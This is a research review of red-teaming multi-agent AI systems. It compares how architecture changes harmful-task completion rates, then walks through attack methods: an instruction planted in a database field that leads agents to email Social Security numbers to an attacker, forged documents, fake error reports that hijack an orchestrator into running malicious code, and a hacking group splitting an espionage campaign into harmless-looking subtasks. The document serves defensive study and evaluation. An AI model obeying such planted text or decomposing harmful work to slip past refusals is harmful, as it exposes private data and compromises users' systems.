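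These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured one case, in which they tried to get models to write useful programs containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write such programs but refused, while the weaker Llama 2 70B usually agreed but lacked the skill. Alone, neither model succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts. When Opus wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and Llama then added the flaw, 43% of attempts succeeded. Giving both steps to the same model brought almost no gain, so the increase came from combining models with different weaknesses.

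In that experiment, the attacker split the work and carried the results from one model to the other. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator may split the work instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

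*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that developers assemble all the agents as they will be deployed and test them together over several rounds. This accounts for the effects of combining those agents, but the result applies only to the system tested. Combining agents can add risks, but it can also make a system safer, because each additional agent might refuse a harmful request. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger and whether that varies by task.

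### Thirteen configurations and one malicious user

The most direct evidence comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which kept harmful requests and scoring fixed while changing the system that received the requests. The attacker is a malicious user who types a harmful request and controls nothing else. The requests come from three existing test sets for single agents and comprise 100 browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud), 160 requests to write malicious code, and 44 desktop tasks (such as forging identity documents). Hagag and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main model and repeated parts of the study with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B. They ran the experiments on an early version of Orbit, their framework for testing multi-agent security.

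Seven of the thirteen configurations vary the agents' roles. One is a single agent with all the tools. In three, an orchestrator directs one executor, giving it a loose plan, a detailed plan or one action at a time. In the other three, an orchestrator directs two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. Two more configurations drop the orchestrator and connect four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four are versions of the mesh and the star, in which an orchestrator directs the specialists, that let each agent see either its own earlier reasoning or the full history of every agent.

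Hagag and colleagues sorted every run into one of four outcomes. In a planning refusal, the system refuses before it acts. In an execution refusal, an agent refuses after receiving its part of the work. In a harmful action, the system takes at least one harmful step but does not finish. In a harmful task, it achieves what the attacker wanted. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o runs that ended in a harmful task for each of the nine configurations that vary roles and topology.

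| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, loose plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star with three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
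| Star with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

#### Roles

On the browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful requests as a single agent and 38% in a star architecture with two specialists. When one executor was added instead, the rate fell slightly. On the code tasks, adding one executor raised the rate from 9.4% to as much as 25%. A developer who had tested the detailed-plan design only in a browser would not have found that it more than doubled the rate for malicious code.

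The effect of adding more specialists is less certain. Hagag and colleagues point out that the code rate falls steadily from two specialists to four, whereas the browser rate falls and then rises. But the differences are at most 11 percentage points, and samples of 100 and 160 could produce them by chance if the runs were independent. The increase from 10% to 38% is much too large to explain that way.

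A developer who measured only success on benign tasks would not have noticed the danger. The single agent completed 39 of 42 benign browser tasks, and the star with two specialists completed 40. Hagag and colleagues describe such systems as both more capable and more vulnerable, but one extra task is weak evidence of greater capability.

They attribute the rise to how a star divides up a request. Each specialist starts with an empty context and sees only the orchestrator's latest instruction. In one browser example, the single agent refused to send a phishing email in a supplier's name. The star with four specialists sent it in four steps, and each specialist only had to fill in a field or press a button.

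This explains why the specialists did not refuse, but it does not explain the orchestrator's behavior, because the orchestrator received the whole request, just as the single agent did. The rate of planning refusals on the browser tasks was 75% for the single agent, 40% with two specialists, and 94% with one executor and a loose plan. The orchestrator's role must therefore affect how often it refuses. Part of the difference may come from the wording of its instructions, since an orchestrator that writes a plan needs different instructions from one that dispatches specialists.

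On the code tasks, later agents refused some requests that the orchestrator had let through. Planning refusals fell from 84.4% for the single agent to 14.4% with two specialists, but execution refusals rose from 2.5% to 35.6%. Counting only planning refusals would have overstated the danger of this design.

#### Topology and memory

With four specialists, the rates for star, chain and mesh were 31%, 16% and 7% on the browser tasks, and 17.5%, 42.5% and 20.6% on the code tasks. The star was the riskiest of the three for browsing and the safest for code. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between star and chain on either set of tasks. Hagag and colleagues describe the mesh as the safest multi-agent design for browsing, but their own figures for an orchestrator with one executor are lower, between 3% and 5%.

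Hagag and colleagues suggest that the agents in a mesh see the whole request and can each refuse it. In the code chain, one agent designs the program, the next writes it, and two more review and test it. This looks like ordinary engineering work, so a malicious specification may seem legitimate by the time it reaches the later agents. The explanation is plausible, but in their summary of the work they say they could not isolate this mechanism from other differences between the environments. The star also has five agents, including the orchestrator, while the chain and the mesh have four. Moving from star to chain changes the number of agents, who sees the original request and who makes the decisions, as well as who can message whom.

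For the desktop tasks, the percentages for star, chain and mesh correspond to 4, 7 and 6 of the 44 requests. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 4% to 21% for the star and from about 8% to 29% for the chain, so the data do not support a ranking. GPT-4o completed at most 2% of the benign desktop tasks in any configuration, so its low harmful rates on desktop tasks may partly reflect an inability to do desktop work.

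Giving agents more memory had small effects in different directions. When every agent could see the full history, the browser rate rose from 31% to 33% in the star and from 7% to 8% in the mesh. The code rate rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. The desktop rate stayed at 9.1% in the star and rose from 13.6% to 18.2% in the mesh. The paper counts one improvement, two deteriorations and three cases of no effect, while the later summary counts one improvement, one unchanged case and four modest deteriorations. Both counts are defensible because they depend on how small a change is treated as an effect.

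Scoring errors are another reason to ignore small differences. Language models judged the outcomes, and researchers checked the cases that an automatic review flagged. They then checked a 10% sample of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7% of the sample. They corrected those, but the unchecked logs probably contain errors at a similar rate.

### Topology under other attackers

Hagag and colleagues tested only direct misuse by a user. Li and colleagues instead tested an attack on one channel between agents. In each run, they replaced the messages on that channel with plausible but incorrect content and left every agent honest. They tested six named topologies, including chain, hub and mesh, with five open-weight models.

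In a simulated customer-service department, an attack on one channel turned a correct result into a wrong one in about 35% of cases when the agents were connected in a chain and 10% when they were connected in a mesh, averaged over channels, tasks and models. In a debate where every agent had the same question, the rate stayed below or at about 7% in every topology. Li and colleagues explain that the customer-service agents each held different facts, so one false message could mislead the supervisor, whereas the debaters could check one another. How the facts were distributed among the agents therefore mattered at least as much as how the agents were connected.

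The chain's poor result also depends on what the attacker controls. A chain of five agents has four channels and a five-agent mesh has twenty, so an attacker with one channel controls a quarter of the communication in the chain but only a twentieth in the mesh. An attacker that instead controls one agent can send on four channels in the mesh but at most one in the chain, so the mesh's advantage in this experiment may not hold against that attacker.

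Architectures also have no stable ranking by how much private information they leak. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compares stars, hierarchies and fully connected groups of up to ten agents. Leakage did not rise steadily with the number of agents, and which topology leaked more depended on the software framework and the model. One of the compared systems has a leakage rate of zero by construction, because its only two agents are both entitled to the information. Averaging in many such pairs could make multi-agent systems look very safe.

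### What an average would mean

A researcher might accept that rates vary and report an average over several topologies. Let r be the rate for each topology and w its weight, with the three weights adding up to 1. The average is then

R = w(star) × r(star) + w(chain) × r(chain) + w(mesh) × r(mesh).

With the three architectures weighted equally, GPT-4o's browser rates of 31%, 16% and 7% average 18.0%, and its code rates of 17.5%, 42.5% and 20.6% average 26.9%. Malicious code therefore looks like the greater problem. If the star has a weight of 80% and the chain and mesh have 10% each, the order reverses, with a browser average of 27.1% and a code average of 20.3%. The two averages are equal when the star's weight is about 60% and the chain and mesh split the rest equally.

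Nobody has agreed on what the weights should be. They could reflect how many products use each topology, how many people use those products or how much damage an attack could do, and all of these change as developers build new systems. Even with good weights, a company that runs a chain for coding would face a rate closer to 42.5% than to either average.

Averages can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models questions on topics such as bias and truthfulness, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. Over 60,112 scored evaluations, the multi-agent scaffold lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. Another scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question among several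 workers and merges their answers. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average for those two models rose by only one point.

Gringras's results also offer some evidence that architecture matters less than Hagag and colleagues suggest. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the questions did not involve an attacker pursuing a harmful task, so there was no malicious plan for a scaffold to break up. Part of the map-reduce effect also came from the measurement itself, because the scaffold removed the answer options from most of the workers' questions. Gringras found that scores on the same questions could differ by about 5 to 20 points with and without such options.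 Researchers comparing architectures should therefore check that the agents still receive the same question.

### Whether a few designs cover most of practice

Developers may never build most of the million graphs. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) identifies four recurring patterns: supervision by a coordinating agent, collaboration among peers, pipelines, and map-reduce. It describes supervision as common and as the best fit for how companies already govern their services.

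In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects as they stood in March 2026, mostly by reading their source code, and found that 21 had no subagents. In 39 of the remaining 49, a parent agent creates or directs the others. Of the other ten, one is a pipeline, four are decentralised swarms and five coordinate through events. The parent-led projects make up 80% of those with subagents, so the 80% weight for the star is plausible. If we leave out the event-driven projects and treat the parent-led ones as stars, the pipeline as a chain and the swarms as meshes, the averages are about 28% for the browser tasks and 18% for code.

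However, these figures count projects, so a product with millions of users counts as much as one with a hundred. The parent-led group also includes several designs, from a simple helper to agents that create further agents at several levels. These differences matter because rates vary even among stars. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, the six star configurations ranged from 3% to 38%, a wider range than the 7% to 31% across mesh, chain and star with four specialists. Even if every developer used a star, a red team would need to know how that star divided tools and instructions among its agents.

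*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that real systems are simpler than they could be in theory. It surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A red team could reasonably begin with short, supervised systems led by one orchestrator. But published tests help little with even this narrower group. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined the 22 that attacked a working system and released materials such as code. Most of that evidence concerned single agents, and the studies were hard to compare because they used different metrics.

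### Whether stronger models remove the differences

GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might refuse harmful requests in any arrangement. Hagag and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the code tasks in any configuration, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7% on the browser tasks. But Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% in a star with two specialists, and Llama 70B went from 27% to 42%.

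With an orchestrator and one executor following a detailed plan, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of browser tasks and took harmful actions without finishing in another 25%. The combined figure is 28%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4 as a single agent. When the orchestrator gave its executor one action at a time, GPT-5.4 refused all 100 requests. Architecture therefore had a large effect on this model, though the main measure, which counts only completed tasks, barely reflected it. On the desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 completed five as a single agent (11.4%) and seven with one executor (15.9%), too few to show much about the effect of delegation. Because the attackers did not revise their requests after a refusal, near-zero rates may hide differences that an adaptive attack would expose.

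The more recent *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) used stronger models and a different attacker. It tested two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An outsider plants forged documents in a collection of files, and the agent must answer a question from that collection. The genuine record is still there, and the forgery has two signs that a careful reader could notice. The table shows how many times out of 180 a system gave the forger's answer to a question that it could answer correctly without the forgery.

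| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegating to the weaker one | Strong model delegating to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, signed expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, signed expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

In Claude Code, the strong model was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker was Haiku 4.5. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it noted that they lacked evidence of origin in all 180 runs, while Haiku's reports noted this in only 96. Delegation between equally capable models did almost no harm, so stronger models help here if every agent is strong.

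The paper's title slightly overstates its results. With the five documents, the combined system failed 75 times, well below the 136 failures of the weaker model, Haiku, on its own. Of the 136 questions that Haiku got wrong, the combined system also got 57 wrong, about as many as expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated. The effect of delegation also depended on the forgery. GPT-5.6-sol, the strong model in Codex, accepted a notice of correction in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, so delegation could add few further failures. Wang and Mannby also forced the strong model to delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by instruction in Codex. An orchestrator that was free to check the files might have done better.

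Mixed systems are nevertheless common. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed systems used more than one model. Some developers send simple subtasks to a cheaper model, the arrangement Wang and Mannby found weak. Others keep an old model running because a newer one breaks their workflow. The 59% overstates the share of systems with a weak reader, because it includes combinations that have little to do with security, such as a language model joined to speech software. The figure may also have changed since the survey, but developers will have a reason to mix models as long as weaker ones cost less. Changing one specialist's model can alter the result even when the diagram of the system stays the same.

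### What may carry over

Attack success rates transfer poorly between architectures, but a method for finding weak points may transfer better. Li and colleagues scored each channel using the shape of the graph and harmless test runs in which they removed the channel or blanked out its messages. They used no attack results. In the customer-service tasks, the 10% of channels with the highest scores accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. The ranking also held up when they rebuilt the workflow in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework.

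They also tried to learn weights for the parts of the score from attack results, and tested those weights on topologies and model families that were not used to learn them. The learned weights did no better than equal weights, so attack results from some architectures did not improve the ranking of channels in another. The company with two branches could use the same scoring method for its star and its chain, and start testing each system at the channels with the highest scores. It would still have to run the attacks on both systems to learn how often they succeed.

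## One system and one threat: leaking private data through an orchestrator

Even if an attack success rate applies only to the system that produced it, a red team can learn a lot by testing one system thoroughly for one kind of harm. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) write that orchestrator systems are hard to red-team in the abstract because they can take so many forms. They therefore chose one threat, the leak of private data, and built a small system in which it could occur.

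Naik and colleagues chose this threat because companies often promote orchestrator systems for searching and summarising business data, where a leak could expose staff, customers or patients. It is less clear how typical the system is. They call it representative of a likely future use case in the paper's online abstract, but of "industry use" in the full text. Their evidence is mostly product pages, company blogs and sample code, which show what vendors offer rather than what their customers run.

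### A private table and a user who can open it

The system is close to the office assistant described earlier, with an orchestrator, a database agent (the "SQL agent" in the paper) and an email agent (the "notification agent"). Neither of these last two agents has any information about the other.

The database has two tables about a company's employees: a public one that includes their departments and a private one that includes their Social Security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only if the assistant's user has the necessary privilege. Otherwise, the agent cannot even discover that the table exists.

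The adversary lacks that privilege, so the agent cannot access the numbers during the adversary's own session. Direct attacks through requests to the assistant therefore fail, however clever the request and whichever model runs the agents. Naik and colleagues added this control because an earlier study of a single database agent had omitted it and so reported attacks that an ordinary safeguard would have stopped.

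The adversary can get text into the public table but can do nothing else. That text has no effect until a privileged user asks a question, much as the guest's message in Ji and colleagues' smart home waits for the owner. The security company AppOmni found the same weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, where text in a low-privileged user's support ticket took effect when an administrator's agent read it.

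### From planted text to email

The attack has five steps. First, the adversary writes an instruction into the department name field of the public table. Second, a privileged user asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in, and the database agent reads the planted instruction along with the answer. Third, the agent follows the instruction and fetches the Social Security numbers, which it can do because the session belongs to a privileged user. Fourth, the agent returns the numbers to the orchestrator and persuades it to have them sent to a certain address. Fifth, the email agent sends them to the adversary.

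The access control works as designed, and no agent exceeds its permissions at any step. The database agent may read the private table for this user, and the email agent may write to any address. Each acts as a confused deputy. Triedman and colleagues studied a related attack, control-flow hijacking, in which the adversary manipulates the orchestrator's choice of the next agent or action, but their attack ended in the execution of malicious code rather than a data leak.

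The paper's formal appendix describes a slightly different route, in which the planted text reaches the orchestrator first and the orchestrator then orders the database agent to open the private table. A company deciding where to put a filter would want to know which route is more common, but the experiments record only whether the numbers arrived at the end.

David C cites a design rule that a model should have no more privileges than the source of the text it handles. This rule would stop both routes. Once the database agent had read a field that unprivileged people can write to, it would lose access to the private table for the rest of the task. But some legitimate questions need both tables, and those would fail too. Naik and colleagues instead recommend, but did not test, checking data on entry, filtering every exchange between agents and alerting a person to suspicious activity.

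### Three thousand runs per model

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts that use four kinds of persuasion. Three present the theft as a step the agent must complete before continuing, three invoke a compliance rule, and three demand an answer in a fixed format with a place for the numbers. The tenth combines all three approaches.

Each text has two versions. The explicit version is for an attacker who knows the database layout, and it includes the exact command for reading the private column. The implicit version leaves the agent to find the column itself. An attacker using the implicit version still has to guess that the company stores Social Security numbers and that the assistant can send email, but both are reasonable guesses about a personnel system.

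The database came in three sizes, with 5, 20 or 100 rows per table and 2, 5 or 10 columns. For each size and version, the researchers combined the ten attacks with five harmless questions and repeated every combination ten times, which gives 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 runs. With three sizes and two versions, each model had 3,000 runs in the base system.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the main experiment, one model ran all three agents. Naik and colleagues dropped two cheaper models that could not answer the harmless questions reliably.

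An attack counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the address the adversary had specified, which a program checked by looking for an exact match. If the database agent fetched the numbers but the orchestrator refused to pass them on, the attack counted as a failure. It also counted as a failure if the numbers went to the wrong outside address, though the company would regard that as a leak. This strict test makes false positives unlikely, but the resulting rates are a lower estimate of how often private data leaked.

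### Results in the base system

The paper reports the expected number of queries per successful attack. If each query leaks the data with probability p, independently of the others, the average wait for the first leak is 1/p queries. With k successes in N runs, the estimate of p is k/N, so the expected number of queries is N/k, which the paper rounds up:

E = ⌈N / k⌉.

For example, 12 successes in 500 runs give 500/12 = 41.7, or 42 queries. A lower number means a more vulnerable system. If no run succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so the paper prints an infinity sign, which this report shows as "none".

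| Model | Explicit: small | Explicit: medium | Explicit: large | Implicit: small | Implicit: medium | Implicit: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 17 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none | none | none | none | none |

The paper's tables give different values for two of these entries. GPT-4.1 mini's result for implicit attacks on the large database appears as both 9 and 13, and Gemini's result for explicit attacks on the small database appears as both 17 and 33. The separate results for each kind of persuasion add up to 9 and 17, so those are probably the right values.

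Hiding the database layout from the attacker gave little protection. Naik and colleagues say it made no substantial difference, which is fair for Gemini but less so for GPT-4.1. The published figures imply that GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers in 81 of 1,500 runs when the attacker knew the layout and in 36 of 1,500 when it did not, which is still often enough to matter.

The size of the database had no consistent effect either. Naik and colleagues suggest that large production databases may therefore be at risk too, but their largest version had only two tables of 100 rows. With a table of a million rows, the system would answer most questions without reading the row that contains the planted text.

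Averaging over ten attacks also hides how much they differ. Of GPT-4.1's 36 leaks under implicit attack, 13 came from the single text that combined the other kinds of persuasion. An attacker who used only that text would have needed about 12 queries per success, compared with 42 across all ten. The best text varied by model. The only text that worked on o4-mini presented the theft as a precondition for continuing, whereas Gemini was most susceptible to appeals to compliance and to the combined text. Choosing the best attack after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates its strength, but a real attacker would also look for a good text before using it.

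Besides leaking data, the planted text often spoiled the answer to the user's question. On the large database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of the questions correctly without an attack and 64.8% with an implicit attack. That is roughly fifteen additional wrong answers for every leak, and some of them might lead an attentive user to inspect the database. Part of the drop may come from how some questions are worded. One asks for the longest department name, and an agent that takes this literally would return the planted text.

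### What no leaks in 500 runs can show

An entry of "none" in the table is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in every 167 queries, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in 500 independent runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation: after n trials without an event, the upper bound is about 3/n.

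The single leak in o4-mini's first set of 500 runs gives an estimated leak rate of 0.2%, with an upper bound of about 0.9%. This is so close to the upper bound for zero leaks that 500 runs can hardly distinguish one leak from none. A system that leaks once per 500 queries on average would show no leaks in 37% of such tests. Naik and colleagues conclude that every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. In the base system, this difference between o4-mini and Claude depends on one run out of 3,000.

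The scale is also very uneven. Two successes in 500 runs give 250 expected queries and one success gives 500, so a single run can make the system look twice as safe. At the low end of the scale, an entry of 4 covers anything from 125 to 166 successes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to published sets of harmful prompts. If a model fails once in a thousand trials, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Claude Sonnet 4's six sets of runs total 3,000, so together they would put the upper bound at about 0.1%.

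That calculation treats the 3,000 runs as independent trials, but they reused ten attacks and five questions. Repeating one attack many times gives a good estimate of how often it works, but much less information about the next attack somebody might write. If the ten attacks were a random sample of all attacks of this kind, the failure of all ten would still allow about 26% of such attacks to work, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. They were not a random sample, so this figure is only a rough guide.

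Low rates can still matter to a company, because one success is enough. Each leak in these tests contained the private table's entire column of Social Security numbers. At a rate of 1 in 500, the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent queries is

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance of at least one leak reaches 50% after about 350 queries and 95% after about 1,500. Naik and colleagues say that in a company with 100 employees, a rate of 1 in 500 could produce a leak within five days. This assumes that each employee asks one question a day, for a total of 500. But a question can cause a leak only if the person asking it is allowed to see the private table. If five employees have that privilege and each asks one question a day, they take 100 working days to ask 500 questions.

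### A weak reader under a strong orchestrator

Naik and colleagues also combined their most resistant model with their most vulnerable one. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the two specialists, the attacker needed 6 to 16 queries per success, depending on the database and attack version. This mixed system was not much more resistant than one built entirely on GPT-4.1 mini. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator received what looked like a normal report, with no direct sign of the malicious text.

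With the models reversed, leaks were rare. Four of the six sets of 500 runs had none, and the other two had six and two (expected values of 84 and 250). The specialists' model therefore mattered far more than the orchestrator's. This agrees with what Wang and Mannby found when a strong model delegated its reading to a weaker one. Both studies tested few combinations, but they used different attacks and different generations of models.

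The eight leaks are also a reason not to credit the specialists alone for preventing leaks. Claude read the database in those runs, as it did in the 3,000 runs without a leak, and only the orchestrator had changed. A vulnerable orchestrator seems to have caused leaks even when a careful model was reading the database.

### One agent, two, three or five

Naik and colleagues ran the attacks on four systems to see whether the number of agents matters. The smallest is a database agent alone. The second adds an orchestrator, the third is the base system with its email agent, and the fourth adds a report writer and a calendar agent. The first two cannot send email, so the researchers changed the attacker's goal from having the agent email the private numbers to having it copy them into the public table, where the adversary could presumably read them.

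The table gives expected queries per success on the medium database, with explicit attacks before the slash and implicit attacks after it.

| Model | Database agent alone (copy) | With orchestrator (copy) | Base system (email) | With two more agents (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 / 25 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 / 250 | 8 / 46 | 17 / 34 | 18 / 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 / 30 | 3 / 41 | 17 / 20 | 20 / 42 |
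| o4-mini | 84 / 250 | 59 / 500 | none / none | none / none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 / none | 9 / 450 | none / none | none / none |

Some of these entries, such as 59 and 450, cannot come from exactly 500 runs, so a few runs may be missing. The broad pattern does not depend on them.

The first two columns are a matched single-agent comparison, because the goal stays the same and only the orchestrator is new. When the attacker knew the layout of the database, adding an orchestrator changed little. When the attacker didn't, the orchestrator made leaks more common in the two GPT-4.1 models. Across all three database sizes, GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers in about 8 of 1,500 runs as a lone database agent and about 31 of 1,500 under an orchestrator. A company that had tested only the database agent would have underestimated the risk. Naik and colleagues do not explain the increase. The orchestrator's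 instructions tell it to follow up on unclear replies, which may have given the database agent more chances to act on the planted text.

The last two columns can also be compared directly because they use identical attacks. The two additional agents had no part in the attack, and their presence made little difference for the GPT-4.1 models. Gemini, however, leaked less than half as often under implicit attack with them present. The paper again gives no reason, and an idle calendar agent would not be a reliable defense for a company.

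Both the system and the attacker's goal change between the second and third columns, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to the email agent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the base system, but as a lone database agent it copied the private numbers in roughly 7% to 11% of runs under explicit attack. Adding an orchestrator left that rate about the same.

In the base system, the attack must pass through more agents, which could make it harder. With Claude, however, the attack appears from the logs to have failed earlier. In an excerpt from the base system, the database agent described the planted text as an apparent malicious injection and ignored it. In an excerpt from the smaller system, the same model treated an almost identical text as a genuine message that was blocking its work. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise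 phishing, and that it therefore treated a demand to send data to an unfamiliar email address as suspicious. This hypothesis fits the logs better than an explanation based on the length of the route.

Running the copying attack on the base system would have been an easy way to separate the two explanations. The base system contains the same orchestrator and database agent as the smaller one, so an adversary who can read the public table could use either attack. Claude's clean record in the base system comes only from tests of the attack that ends in an email. A company that took that record as evidence that its own Claude-based system was safe could overlook the copying attack.

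### How the text gets there and who reads it

All of these rates assume that the malicious text is already in the database. Naik and colleagues deliberately leave out how it gets there, since this depends on the company's other software. They suggest that an entry-level employee might have permission to add records, or that a customer might file a complaint that a program stores automatically. The complaint is a convincing route, but it would put the text in a field for complaints, while in the experiments it was in the field for department names, which few outsiders could edit and many databases would limit to a short entry.

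The user must also ask a question that leads the agent to the text. All five test questions concern departments, and one is about the employee whose record contains the attack. Questions in an ordinary week would be more varied. If one privileged question in twenty led the agent to the planted text, GPT-4.1's rate of one leak per 34 queries, for implicit attacks on the medium database, would fall to one per 680. Neither this lower rate nor the difficulty of planting the text makes the attack unrealistic, but a company needs to account for both when estimating its own risk.

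The study also doesn't show whether a chain or a mesh would leak more, because its three multi-agent systems are all stars. Preliminary tests on medical and financial data don't settle whether leakage depends on the subject of the database. They used a lone database agent and a separate set of five attacks, and the few reported values are consistent with as few as twenty runs per entry.

### Fixed attacks and newer models

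The ten attacks were fixed, whereas a real attacker who failed could try something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants could revise their attacks after seeing the agent's response. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through text that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

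The competition tested single agents, and participants could see the conversation before writing their attacks, which few real attackers could do. Its rates therefore do not carry over to the orchestrator system. Its results do suggest that ten texts are very unlikely to come close to covering the possible attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly concludes that a defence's success against a fixed set of attacks is not evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts.

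*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on a reconstruction of Naik and colleagues' system. It used new attack texts because the original study had released neither code nor data. Without added safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B each had an exposure score of 0.1%, while Grok-4.3 had 16.3%. The first two models completed 65% and 78% of the legitimate tasks in the same test, so an inability to use the system does not fully explain their low scores.

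Kachuee and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no exposure) to 1 (a complete leak) and averaged the grades, so these scores are not attack success rates. A score of 16.3% could mean complete leaks in about one run in six or partial leaks in many more, so it cannot be converted into expected queries per success and compared with the earlier results.

The attacks may also have been easier to resist than the originals. Adding a fixed reminder to incoming text, telling the agent to keep to its task, reduced Grok-4.3's score from 16.3% to 0.4%. The newer GPT and Muse models may be much safer than GPT-4.1, or the new texts may be less persuasive. Running the original ten attacks on the newer models would help distinguish these explanations, but Naik and colleagues gave the full set only to the paper's reviewers, for security reasons.

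## Single-threat attacks from outside, through the interface and from within

The adversary in *OMNI-LEAK* could write to one field of a database. Other researchers have also built attacks around a single threat, but their attackers control a web page, a user account, the messages to one agent, or several agents. Controlling a web page requires the least access and controlling agents the most, but the published success rates do not follow that order.

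### A web page that redirects the orchestrator

In the 2025 study by Triedman and colleagues, every agent is honest and the attacker cannot send the system any requests. The attacker controls only a web page or file that the user asks the system to open. The attack, known as control-flow hijacking, disguises data from that page or file as the metadata that guides an orchestrator's next step.

A malicious document contains a fake error report stating that the system can read the document only by running it as a program. The agent that opens files does only its usual job, reading the document and passing this text on. The orchestrator treats the report as genuine and calls the agent that runs code, and the program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

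Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen (with three ways of choosing the next agent), Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main test, a web page led the system to download a file that carried the attack. They ran each combination of two user-request wordings and three false error reports ten times, for 60 runs per system and model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the system executed the malicious program.

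| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 58 | 67 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 64 | 70 |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 58 | 77 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | – | – | 53 | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 45 | 49 |

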